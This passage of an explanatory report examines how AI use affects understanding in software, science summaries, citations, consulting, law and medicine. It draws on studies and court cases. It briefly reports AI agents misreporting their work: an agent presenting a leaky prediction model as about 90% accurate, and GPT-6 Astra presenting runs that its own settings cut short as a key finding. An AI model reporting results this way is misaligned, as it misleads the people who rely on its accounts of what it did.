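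Latif and colleagues also watched 14 developers build a small application with their own tools, and stopped each one midway to ask for an explanation, a repair or a change. Developers understood code if they had written it or if it followed conventions that their team shared. Seniority did not determine who understood it. Several participants kept files of these conventions so that the agent would write in the team's usual style. Shared conventions could let a team understand code that none of its members wrote, although 14 sessions are too few to show how well this works.

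### Whether harm has followed

Storey's stalled student team and the accounts that Tavantzis and colleagues collected show that poor understanding has made maintenance slow or difficult for some teams. There is much less evidence of serious public harm. To blame an outage on cognitive debt, an investigator would have to show that the fault was in AI-written code and that people who understood the code would have prevented the outage or fixed it sooner.

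Surveys in which managers say that AI code has caused outages rarely settle whether the hazard is real, because a manager may not know who or what wrote the faulty line. Surveys that software vendors commission call for particular caution, because a company that sells testing or monitoring tools benefits from an alarming result.

Even an accurate count of outages involving AI-written code would mislead unless it were compared with the share of new code that AI writes. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic that its agent Claude Code wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's own software as of May 2026. If AI writes 80% of a firm's new code and that code is exactly as reliable as the rest, about 80% of the outages that new code causes will involve AI.

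### Agents that maintain their own code

Defenders of AI coding can reply that a program's owners no longer need to understand it, because an agent can explain, test and repair it. The four experiments hardly address this reply, because each tested people's understanding without the AI tool that had written the code, although Balepur's students kept a limited chatbot. The results therefore show what happens if the agent is unavailable or fails. A fairer test would give the same current agent to people who had written a system and to people who had only accepted it from an AI, then compare how well each group changed it.

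The leading models in Epoch AI's tests did best on well-defined tasks such as coding, which supports the reply. But six of Oertel's participants described loops in which they pasted in an error message, received new code and got another error. Better models should make such loops rarer, but people who get stuck in one have to understand the code or start again. An agent's explanation is also weaker evidence than a colleague's, because models can explain a concept correctly and still misapply it.

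Lyu and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build coding agents, most of them at large technology companies, and surveyed another 80. These people have early access to the tools and good reason to believe in them, but they still reported that agents add code faster than developers can understand and review it.

The researchers describe one response, "regenerative software", in which a team keeps the specifications, tests and infrastructure, and has an agent rebuild the code from them when needed. Naur similarly thought that a new team could not recover a program's theory from its documents alone, and would do better to discard the program's text and solve the problem afresh. But he wanted the new team to build its own theory as it did so, whereas an agent can rebuild the program without anyone building a theory of it.

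When code can be rebuilt on demand, understanding it matters less and getting the specification and tests right matters more. Lyu and colleagues found that teams can come to treat tests as the standard of correctness just because they exist. Storey makes a related point about intent debt, which is that an agent may competently pursue the wrong goal if nobody recorded what the system is for.

If the subscription business renamed its login records and the customer model stopped working, an agent could find the cause, repair it, add a test and explain the repair correctly. The model would then go back to predicting its own label with 97% accuracy. Rebuilding it from scratch would not help either, because the specification requires an accurate model and the test checks for one. To catch the mistake, somebody would have to ask which customers had really cancelled, which doesn't require reading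 any code.

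## Research summaries and citations

Programmers can run code to see whether it fails, but a research summary has no equivalent test, and a reader who sees only the summary cannot tell what it leaves out. Take an invented study that reports this result:

> In a 12-week trial, 180 women aged 60 to 75 with mildly raised blood pressure took drug A or a placebo. Average systolic pressure fell by 4 mmHg more with drug A. The trial excluded people with kidney disease and was too small to detect rare side effects.

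An AI tool might summarise it like this (also invented):

> Drug A lowers blood pressure in older adults. It is safe and effective, and doctors should consider it for patients with hypertension.

The study doesn't support the summary, though nothing in the summary looks wrong and all of it may be true. The summary changes the 180 women to "older adults", a group that includes men and people of 85. It presents the result of one trial as a general fact about the drug and omits the modest size of the effect. It calls the drug "safe", although the trial could not have detected rare harms, and adds advice to doctors that isn't in the study. A doctor treating an 80-year-old man with kidney disease would find several reasons for caution in the original, all of which the summary leaves out.

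### How often models overgeneralise

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often language models overgeneralize findings when they summarize research. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Of these, 4,300 summarized abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and 600 summarized full medical articles.

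They scored a text as generalised if any of its conclusions described a whole category without a quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), stated a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. They used the original text as the standard of comparison and did not judge whether its claims were justified. The table shows how many texts out of 100 had a generalised conclusion.

| | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
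|---|---|---|
| Original medical abstracts | 20 | |
| *Older models* | | |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – |
| *Newer models, tested in March 2025* | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

One trial found that two specific doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

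LLaMA 3.3's summaries generalised in 89% of cases and the abstracts in 20%, so the summaries did so about four and a half times as often. The paper describes the summaries as 39 times more likely to generalise, which can't be literally true given the abstracts' 20% rate. The 39 is a ratio of odds, where odds are the cases with a generalisation divided by the cases without one. The raw figures give (89/11) / (20/80) ≈ 32, and the paper's statistical adjustments raise this to 39.

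Telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion, except with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction may work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. Lowering the "temperature", the setting that controls how random a model's wording is, cut the odds by 76%, though many chatbot websites don't let users change it.

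Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models with experts who had summarised the same 100 medical articles for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. This is a demanding comparison for the models, because a university press office might exaggerate more than *Journal Watch* does. The comparison did not include Claude, the most faithful family of models.

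These figures measure how often summaries generalised, not how often they made false statements. A summary could count as generalised just for changing "reduced" to "reduces", even if it added "the study suggests". Many writers make the same change without meaning to claim more.

By this measure, the March 2025 models were mostly less accurate than the older ones. Even Claude's count rose from 19 to 40, although 40 was not quite significantly different from the result for the abstracts. The comparison is imperfect because most of the newer models ran on their public websites, while the older ones in the table ran at a fixed temperature. All ten models are now out of date, so the results don't establish an error rate or a trend for late 2026.

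Current models can still build a clear report around a claim that the evidence doesn't support. GPT-6 Astra did this in Epoch AI's October 2026 tests, when its own settings cut runs short and it presented those runs as a key finding. Automated tests of AI research reports often check each claim separately against a source, which might not catch this kind of mistake. Jing describes a 2026 benchmark, ReportLogic, which found that adding headings, numbering or "evidence" labels can make a report look better organised without giving its claims any more support.

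### Reading a summary instead of the text

Even a faithful summary can also leave its reader knowing less. In *Differential effects of GPT-based tools on comprehension of standardized passages*, Etkin, Etkin and colleagues (2025) gave 195 Americans aged 18 to 22 five passages from the ACT, a college admission test. Each person read one passage without AI and one only as a GPT-4 summary. They read the other three in full, one with an AI-made outline, one with a chatbot that answered questions, and one with a "Socratic" chatbot that discussed the passage with them. After each passage, they answered ten multiple-choice questions without access to the full text.

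The paper's main conclusion is that AI tools helped weaker readers and hurt stronger ones. However, the researchers sorted people by their score on the passage they read without AI, then used that same score as the baseline. Extreme scores tend to move back towards the average on the next test, as detection rates at the Polish colonoscopy centres may have done. This alone could make any tool seem to help weaker readers and hurt stronger ones, which is the pattern all four tools showed.

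Etkin and colleagues also sorted people by their earlier results on college admission tests (the SAT or ACT), which avoids the problem:

| Average quiz score | Full passage, no AI | AI summary only | Passage with Socratic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher admission scores (71 people) | 76.5% | 67.6% | 72.1% |
| Lower admission scores (71 people) | 66.2% | 61.5% | 71.7% |
| Took neither test (53 people) | 62.1% | 56.8% | 70.2% |

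The stronger readers scored about nine percentage points lower with the summary than with the full passage. The other two groups each scored about five points lower. Chance could explain those smaller drops, but there is no sign that summaries helped weaker readers. Across all 195 people, the average score was about 69% with the passage and 62% with the summary. The Socratic chatbot, which kept the full text on the screen, significantly helped the two weaker groups.

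The ACT's questions are about the full passages, so people who read a summary could lose points for details they never saw, even if they understood the whole summary. Whether the missing details matter depends on what they need the text for. A scientist deciding which of fifty papers to read can do without most details, but the doctor in the drug A example needs to know whom the trial excluded.

Larger experiments had similar results. dig.watch's *Study finds AI summaries can flatten understanding compared with reading sources* reports seven experiments in which more than 10,000 people learned about topics such as gardening and health from a chatbot or an ordinary web search. Chatbot users learned faster but less deeply, and could give fewer concrete facts afterwards. They also wrote advice on the topic, which raters found less informative and less trustworthy than advice from people who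 had searched the web.

### Invented references

Language models can cite nonexistent papers as fluently as real ones. Fabricated citations are easier to count than overgeneralised summaries, because whether a paper exists is a yes-or-no question.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives. They searched for each title in two large scholarly databases and found matches for 95.1% of the references. They then used a language model to help remove items that were not academic works and clean up badly extracted titles, and searched for the rest on Google Scholar. Some real references fail such a search because the source is obscure or the software misread the title, so Zhao and colleagues used the failure rate from before ChatGPT's release as a baseline and counted only the excess as invented.

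| Archive | Invented share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mathematics, physics, computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law, humanities) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (published biomedical papers) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trend continued to December, the four archives gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. At about 30 references per preprint, the arXiv rate is roughly one invented reference for every eight or nine preprints. Most of the growth came from papers in which many references could be matched but a few could not. Small teams and authors with few earlier publications were the most likely to include invented references.

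Other researchers have found far fewer fabricated references. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a study in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues, who found a fabricated reference in one biomedical paper out of 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose by 2 percentage points, or one paper in 50, even in the archive with the smallest increase.

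The two studies measured different things. Topaz and colleagues counted references they had identified as fabricated, and a strict standard of proof can greatly reduce such a count. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), for example, researchers checked 464 suspicious references in computing education papers by hand and could confirm only 30 as invented. Zhao and colleagues did not have to prove that any single reference was fabricated, but their excess would also include real references that had become harder to match for some other reason. The excess is larger in papers whose wording suggests AI use, so AI probably accounts for much of it. Both studies found a steep rise, though the exact rate remains uncertain.

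That rise could have happened even if models got better at citing, because the number of invented references in print also depends on how many authors ask AI for references and how many check them. In experiments from 2023 to 2025 cited by Zhao and colleagues, between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references that models supplied were invented. Even at the lowest of those rates, unchecked AI suggestions would need to make up only about 2% of all arXiv references to produce the 0.39% in the table.

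Reviewers at leading conferences have missed many invented references. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined every paper from three major language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 with at least one invented reference. Half were from EMNLP 2025, which had accepted more than 100 of these papers for its main programme or its secondary "Findings" collection. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites an analysis by Ansari of 100 invented citations in 53 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Two thirds of those citations were complete fabrications.

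Zhao and colleagues also measured how many invented references got past each stage of checking. Submissions that arXiv's moderators rejected had about 4.5 times the rate of invented references of those they accepted. But the moderators do not systematically check reference lists, and 78.8% of invented references got through. Among 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references that later appeared in journals, 85.3% of the invented references were still in the published version. These percentages directly estimate *m*, the share of hidden errors that get past a check, and they are high for an error that anyone can find by searching for a title.

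Searching for a reference by title may also become less reliable. A growing number of Google Scholar entries exist only because other papers cite the works listed, so an author who looks up an invented reference may find an entry that seems to confirm it.

An invented reference shows that nobody opened the cited work and raises the question of what else nobody checked, though it does not make the paper's results wrong. Zhao and colleagues consider citing a real paper for a claim it does not make to be more common and harder to detect. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, identifies this error as something researchers need to check for when AI reviews the literature for them. Searching for the title won't reveal it; somebody has to read the cited paper and understand it well enough to compare it with the claim.

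### Producing more and understanding less

*Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) argues that AI might reduce scientific understanding even if it made no errors. Messeri and Crockett reviewed what scientists hope AI will do and found four roles: an Oracle that reads and summarises the literature, a Surrogate that stands in for human participants or other sources of data, a Quant that analyses large datasets, and an Arbiter that reviews papers. Scientists hope these roles will make science more productive and objective. Messeri and Crockett warn that scientists who trust AI in these roles risk three illusions of understanding.

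- **Explanatory depth:** Scientists overrate their own understanding, as people did with zippers in Rozenblit and Keil's study. A researcher who has read AI summaries of 200 papers might feel at home in a field without being able to explain its main results.
- **Exploratory breadth:** Scientists believe they are considering every hypothesis they could test, when they are considering only those that AI tools can test. Psychologists who replaced their participants with chatbots could study written answers but might stop asking questions that require watching people together in a room.
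- **Objectivity:** Scientists believe that an AI tool has no point of view, or represents every point of view, when it reflects its training data and the choices of its developers.

The first illusion is an individual error, and experiments on how well people understand AI output can test for it. The other two concern whole fields. If most scientists adopt the same tools, some methods and questions may crowd out the rest, and the illusions make this hard to notice. Messeri and Crockett argue that better models would not solve the problem and might even make it worse, because people would trust them more.

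One possible reply is that science can do without understanding as long as its predictions are right. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) notes that the philosopher Carl Hempel considered understanding a subjective by-product of scientific work, with no place in the philosophy of science. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) answers that people cannot contest or correct what they do not understand, so a community that could no longer explain its findings would lose control of its direction. It adds that no individual holds all scientific understanding, so, as in an organisation, what matters is whether somebody in the field can explain a result.

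Another reply accepts that AI could narrow science but asks when it would. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, built a simulation in which each research team's strategy is a list of *N* yes-or-no decisions, *d*₁ to *d*_N. The quality of a strategy is

*f*(*d*) = (1/*N*) × Σ *φ*ᵢ,

where *φ*ᵢ is the contribution of decision *i*. That contribution depends on the decision itself and on *K* of the others. When *K* is zero, a team can settle each decision separately. When *K* is large, a change that improves one part of the strategy can spoil another.

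In the researchers' example, teams are looking for a drug for a neglected disease. AI can advise on some decisions, such as how to screen molecules by computer, but not on others, such as how to involve patients in a trial. Teams can also experiment within their own expertise or copy a more successful team. The same AI advice can serve every team if the best way to screen molecules hardly depends on the other decisions. But if it depends on them heavily, advice that suits one team may be wrong for another, and teams that all follow it settle too early on similar, mediocre strategies.

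In the simulation, uniform AI advice helped only when the problem split neatly into parts and teams relied on AI moderately. Otherwise it harmed the community's results in the long run. Advice tailored to each team's other decisions helped under a much wider range of conditions. Fazelpour and colleagues add that real AI tools could give such advice only if scientists wrote down much that they now leave out, such as their practical reasons for choosing a method. The simulation can show which conditions would make AI narrow science, but not whether they are common.

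Published research suggests that some narrowing has happened. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, used a language model to identify research that relied on AI. They found that AI use was associated with greater impact for individual scientists but a narrower focus for science as a whole. Zhao and colleagues found that in papers with invented references, even the real references leaned towards authors who were already prominent. Neither finding proves that AI narrowed anyone's thinking. Scientists may use AI mostly in fields where large datasets already exist, and inexperienced authors may cite famous names with or without a chatbot.

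### What scientists report

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, partly test the claim that science will produce more and understand less. The researchers, from Google, Google DeepMind, MIT and other universities, surveyed 637 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research.

In the survey described in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, about 41% of scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. Hall notes that the researchers recruited participants through online panels, so the survey may include too many frequent AI users. The scientists' estimates of their own time savings may also be unreliable,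 because developers in METR's 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI had sped them up.

The survey supports the first half of Messeri and Crockett's claim better than the second, because scientists reported getting more done but nobody tested what they understood. A backlog of hypotheses isn't evidence of an illusion of understanding either, since scientists who call a hypothesis untested know they haven't established it. Scientists also reported a tilt towards safer questions, which is the finding closest to Messeri and Crockett's worry because it would narrow what a field explores.

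Codreanu told Hall that, among scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output and 46% spend more than a quarter. This suggests that many scientists don't simply trust AI, though it doesn't show how many errors they catch.

Chat records are harder to interpret. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use, so the problems with summaries and references are relevant to the most common scientific uses. On average, scientists followed up on the output after about a third of their requests for help carrying out research, and did so more often when a request required more expertise. The other two thirds may include answers they accepted without checking, checked outside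 the chat, or had no need to check. Liao and colleagues also found that scientists exploring new directions often ask AI to propose what to investigate. If many people in a field ask the same model similar questions, they may get similar proposals, as in the simulation with uniform advice.

A case in Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* shows why more hypotheses do not immediately mean more knowledge. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024, before they had published the answer, he described the problem to Co-Scientist, a Google DeepMind agent. Within two days it returned five possible explanations and ranked the team's own answer first. The essay says that this would have saved the team years. It would have given them an excellent place to start, but Penadés could recognise the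 first explanation as correct because his laboratory had already done the work. A team without those results would still have needed experiments to find out which of the five plausible explanations was true.

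## Professionals working beyond their own competence

José Penadés could judge Co-Scientist's five explanations because he had worked on the problem for years. Many people now use AI for work they have never trained for. Ma and colleagues cite an OpenAI analysis that found 16.8% of workplace ChatGPT use involved work outside the user's occupation. They give the example of a product manager who describes an interactive prototype to an agent and no longer depends entirely on an engineer to build it.

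Using AI to build a prototype outside one's own field is fairly safe, because the owner can click the buttons and see what happens. A statistical analysis or a legal brief is riskier, because someone from outside the field may see nothing wrong with a bad one. When such work fails, either nobody involved knew enough to recognise the error, or somebody could have found it but did not check. A firm can require checks, but if nobody involved knows enough to do them, it has to bring in someone who does.

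### Consultants with GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known experiment on professionals and generative AI. In 2023, when GPT-4 was new, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompt writing.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked some of the consultants to think up a new product and plan its launch, a job divided into 18 small tasks. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of about 40% higher quality. Other consultants got a business case designed to be too hard for GPT-4, because solving it meant combining figures from a spreadsheet with evidence from interviews. Without AI, 84.5% of these consultants reached the correct answer, compared with only 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with GPT-4.

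Consultants solve business cases for a living, and most of those without AI solved this one. So most of the people who went wrong with GPT-4 had the necessary knowledge. This is a clear case of over-reliance, because many of them would have found the answer on their own.

The researchers picked a case that GPT-4 would get wrong, so the gap of about 19 points measures how people responded to the model's errors, not how often it made them. A current model might well solve the same case, but current models fail at other tasks, and consultants who could not tell which tasks GPT-4 would fail at may have the same difficulty with its successors.

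### A model of departures with no record of departures

Ma and colleagues studied 20 employees of one large technology company, most of whom were working on a task outside their own profession. The participants were five data scientists, five designers, five product managers and five software engineers. Each had 30 minutes with the same agent, GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6, and talked through what they were doing as they worked.

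The company had used the task to test applicants for a data-science job, who had several days to complete it without AI. The task was to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave and to write it up in a notebook (a document that combines code, results and text). The dataset included measures such as hours spent in meetings and on email, but did not record who had left. The instructions stated this and told participants they would have to construct or simulate the missing information.

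When the agent was left to produce a solution in one go, it made the same mistake as in the customer analysis and reported an accuracy of about 90% or higher. An invented example with eight employees shows why such a figure can mean little. In it, the agent labels people "likely to leave" if they have more than 20 hours of meetings and more than 5 hours of evening work a week. It then trains a model to predict this label from the same meeting and evening hours. The last column shows who actually left, which nobody on the project knows.

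| Employee | Meeting hours | Evening hours | Agent's label | Model's prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 9 | leaves | leaves | stayed |
| B | 22 | 7 | leaves | leaves | left |
| C | 26 | 8 | leaves | leaves | stayed |
| D | 23 | 2 | stays | stays | stayed |
| E | 12 | 8 | stays | stays | left |
| F | 10 | 1 | stays | stays | left |
| G | 14 | 3 | stays | stays | stayed |
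| H | 9 | 2 | stays | stays | stayed |

The model matches the label every time, so the notebook reports 100% accuracy. But the model is right about what happened to only four of the eight people. It misses two of the three who left and wrongly predicts that two who stayed would leave. Predicting that nobody would leave would have been right for five of the eight.

Data scientists call this mistake label leakage, because the information that determines the answer has leaked into the model's inputs. Testing the model on data held back from training, the usual guard against misleading accuracy figures, would not help here because the agent would label the held-back employees by the same rule. Removing the two columns from the inputs would stop the leakage, but the model would then be predicting heavy workloads, and its accuracy would still be no evidence about departures. Without real records,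 the agent can honestly present the notebook only as a demonstration of how such a model would work, with a clear note that the accuracy figure means nothing yet.

### Who finished and who understood

The researchers graded each notebook for completeness and validity (whether the analysis was sound). They also asked participants five questions about their own work: whether the data had recorded departures, which model they had used, what its inputs were, how they had defined a departure, and whether the model had leakage. They classed participants as experts or novices based on self-rated data-science experience and skills, so a "novice" could be a very senior designer.

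| | 8 experts | 12 novices |
|---|---|---|
| Notebooks with a trained model | 6 | 9 |
| Notebooks with label leakage | 4 | 7 |
| Average validity | 59% | 50% |
| Average understanding | 51% | 22% |
| Could not say whether the data recorded departures | 3 | 5 |

Eleven of the 15 trained models had leakage, and none of the 11 people who built them noticed. Expertise gave little protection, since two thirds of the experts' models had leakage, compared with just over three quarters of the novices'. Two participants, both data scientists, noticed or deliberately avoided the problem. Two novices also produced models without leakage, but neither showed awareness of the problem.

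The experts understood their work better on average, but three of the eight scored zero. One expert with a low score had passed the whole job to three further agents, did not look at their intermediate steps, and ran out of time before reviewing the result. "I don't verify thousands of lines of code", the expert said. The gap between 51% and 22% could be due to chance, because the groups were small and the scores varied widely. A simple *t*-test on the published averages gives *p* ≈ 0.12.

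The difference between finishing and understanding is clearer. The seven participants who scored better on understanding had completed 30% of the notebook on average, while the eleven who scored worse had completed 76% (*p* = 0.015). Two designers handed in complete notebooks and scored zero for understanding. One of them had sent the agent only two messages, the first giving the full instructions and requesting a plan, and the second asking whether the prototype met all the requirements. That question could reveal a missing part, but the fault was in how the parts fitted together. Another participant had agents criticise each other's work, which did not expose the leakage either.

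At the other extreme, one data scientist answered every question correctly but had completed only an eighth of the notebook. A designer who spent the session asking the agent about concepts built nothing and could not recall the details afterwards.

The trade-off between finishing the notebook and understanding it probably depends on the deadline. Participants had half an hour for a job that normally takes days, and with more time some might have done both. The scoring may also exaggerate the trade-off. If a participant had not built a part of the model, the researchers marked questions about that part as not applicable, so people who had built little could score well on fewer questions.

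### Trust and supervision

Participants who trusted AI more were more confident in their notebooks (a correlation of 0.68) and more satisfied with using the agent, but their notebooks were no more complete or valid. They also tended to have more data-science expertise (a correlation of 0.51), which may partly explain their confidence.

Novices also overestimated how closely they supervised the agent. Before the session, all participants rated from 1 to 5 how much control they keep when working with AI, and the researchers later rated how much they had exercised in the session. Seven of the 12 novices rated their control higher than the researchers did, and none rated it lower. Among the experts, three rated theirs higher and five lower. The participants were rating their usual work, so some of the difference may come from the unfamiliar task. Still, staff may overstate how closely they supervise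 AI when an employer asks them.

Missing knowledge and skipped checks both contributed to the failures. Two designers read the agent's output carefully, one of them trying to go line by line, yet both scored only 38% for validity. One said while reading that they did not understand the material and could not really "pick out issues". More diligence would not have helped them. The expert who handed everything to agents, by contrast, had relevant training but never looked at the result.

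A later part of the session suggests that even people with the right knowledge skip some checks. Working without AI, participants reviewed a flawed notebook on another topic. It included correlations of around −0.005, followed by an explanation of what a negative correlation would mean. Nobody objected, although five of the 20 participants were data scientists, who would surely know that −0.005 is practically zero. Participants rarely compared a claim with the numbers behind it, but most caught mistakes that were visible in the text itself. For example, 70% noticed a plan to exclude non-users from an analysis of who uses a product.

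Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies. They observed 20 people from one company on one task, and nobody worked on the main task without AI, so the results can't show whether the agent reduced anyone's understanding. A designer without AI would probably have produced no model at all. But the study shows that professionals using a current agent under a plausible deadline can produce a worthless analysis without realising it is worthless.

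### Invented cases in court

Nobody acted on the notebooks, but lawyers file their work with a court and face penalties if it is false. The problem became widely known in 2023, when a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief full of court cases that ChatGPT had made up. The researcher Damien Charlotin has since built a public database of such incidents. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 cases in late November 2026.

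Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists 2,334 decisions. In most, a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material; in a few, AI use was only alleged. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in October, of which 885 concerned people without a lawyer and 587 concerned lawyers. Only 116 of the entries concerning lawyers recorded a professional sanction.

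The two groups fail for different reasons. Lawyers know how to look up a case, but people who represent themselves are working fully beyond their competence. They may not know how to look one up, or that they need to, and many use AI because they can't get a lawyer.

The Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), an order from the federal appeals court for the western United States, shows how trained people failed to catch invented cases. Two Californian immigration lawyers represented a family seeking asylum. Their firm employed unlicensed law graduates to write the legal arguments, and one of the lawyers signed the briefs. The opening brief cited two cases that do not exist, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder", and attributed quotations to two real judgments that do not contain them.

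The lawyers said the firm prohibited generative AI and required the writers to check their citations. But the lawyers admitted that they "do not normally vet citations" when reviewing a brief, so nobody made sure that the writers followed either rule. The government's lawyers did not point out the invented cases in their reply. One of the family's own lawyers found them while preparing for the hearing.

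The lawyers then told the court that the citations were typing errors and offered two real cases with similar names, Udo v. Garland and Lai v. Holder. The judges read both and found that neither supported the point at issue. At the hearing, one of the lawyers denied three times that anyone had used AI, then conceded that it was "possible". The lawyers later accepted that the citations had probably come from AI.

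On 3 June 2026 the court fined each of them $2,500 and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It also ordered them to send the decision to their clients and to the judges in all their pending cases. For two years, everyone at the firm must state under penalty of perjury whether they used AI in a filing. The judges said they might have been more lenient if the lawyers had admitted the problem at once. The mistakes did not harm the family, because the court had already granted their petition.

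The judges said that lawyers break the rules when they sign and file a false brief, whoever or whatever wrote it, and stressed that they were not punishing anyone for using AI. That principle makes a person with the right training responsible for checking the brief, but the check only works if that person looks up the cited cases.

### Misread cases

The invented cases in *LNU v. Blanche* got through because nobody looked them up, which anyone with access to a legal database could have done. The Ninth Circuit distinguishes such fabrications from inaccuracies, in which a real case does not support the claim. The lawyers' second brief also contained inaccuracies. For example, it cited *Singh v. Gonzales* on translation errors and a witness's credibility, but that case is about a request filed too late. A reader needs little legal training to notice that a judgment is about a different subject.

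Other inaccuracies take legal knowledge to find. The judges list typical ones: misunderstanding what a court decided, presenting the losing side's argument as the ruling, and ignoring which courts bind which others. They warn that inaccuracies "may prove more dangerous to our profession in the long run" than fabrications, because lawyers and judges are more likely to miss them. They cite a study by Magesh and colleagues that tested two AI research tools made for lawyers in 2024. One of them gave false or unsupported answers to 17% of the questions, and the other to 33%. The judges acknowledge that newer versions may do better.

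Invented citations seem to be getting rarer. Robert reports that Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools and does not consider the problem a major one, telling the magazine, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered". The fall is more impressive because AI use has been rising. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer trainees said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

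But the database contains only errors that somebody noticed and a court wrote about. If models now invent fewer cases but still misread real ones, the count would fall even if just as many bad arguments reached the courts. Nobody knows how many filings involve AI, so the count can't be turned into an error rate.

In a fee dispute, Withers v. City of Aberdeen, both sides filed briefs with citations that AI had invented, according to *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe. In June 2026 the judge removed all four lawyers from the case and criticised their "practice of blindly relying on technology". This happened even though courts should be better protected than most workplaces, because each side has every reason to look for the other's mistakes.

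### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

No opposing party challenges a consultant's report. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. The report reviewed the computer system that helps penalise welfare recipients who do not meet requirements such as looking for work.

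According to Australian press reports, Christopher Rudge, a legal scholar at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist, including a book attributed to a law professor at his own university. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, in which it disclosed that its team had used GPT-4o. The department said that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

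The references are another case of a skipped check. Deloitte's staff could have searched for each title, and so could the officials who accepted the report. Rudge's knowledge of the field made him suspicious straight away, but a junior employee with a search engine could have found the same errors.

Correcting the references does not establish whether the analysis was sound. If the recommendations stayed the same after Deloitte removed the false sources, either they had never depended on those sources or they were not properly reconsidered. A government department often hires consultants because it lacks their expertise, so it may be unable to tell which. The refund shows that the department paid for work that someone had not checked, but not that this left anyone on a benefit worse off.

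### Physicians given wrong advice

An experiment can measure how often trained people accept wrong advice, which court cases and press reports cannot show because the occasions when people reject it go unreported. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output.

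Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o along with their usual reference sources. Half saw the original recommendations, and half saw versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from then scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

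| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups saw the same advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the whole difference comes from the other three cases, where the flawed advice lowered correct first-choice diagnoses by about 37 points. Only about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

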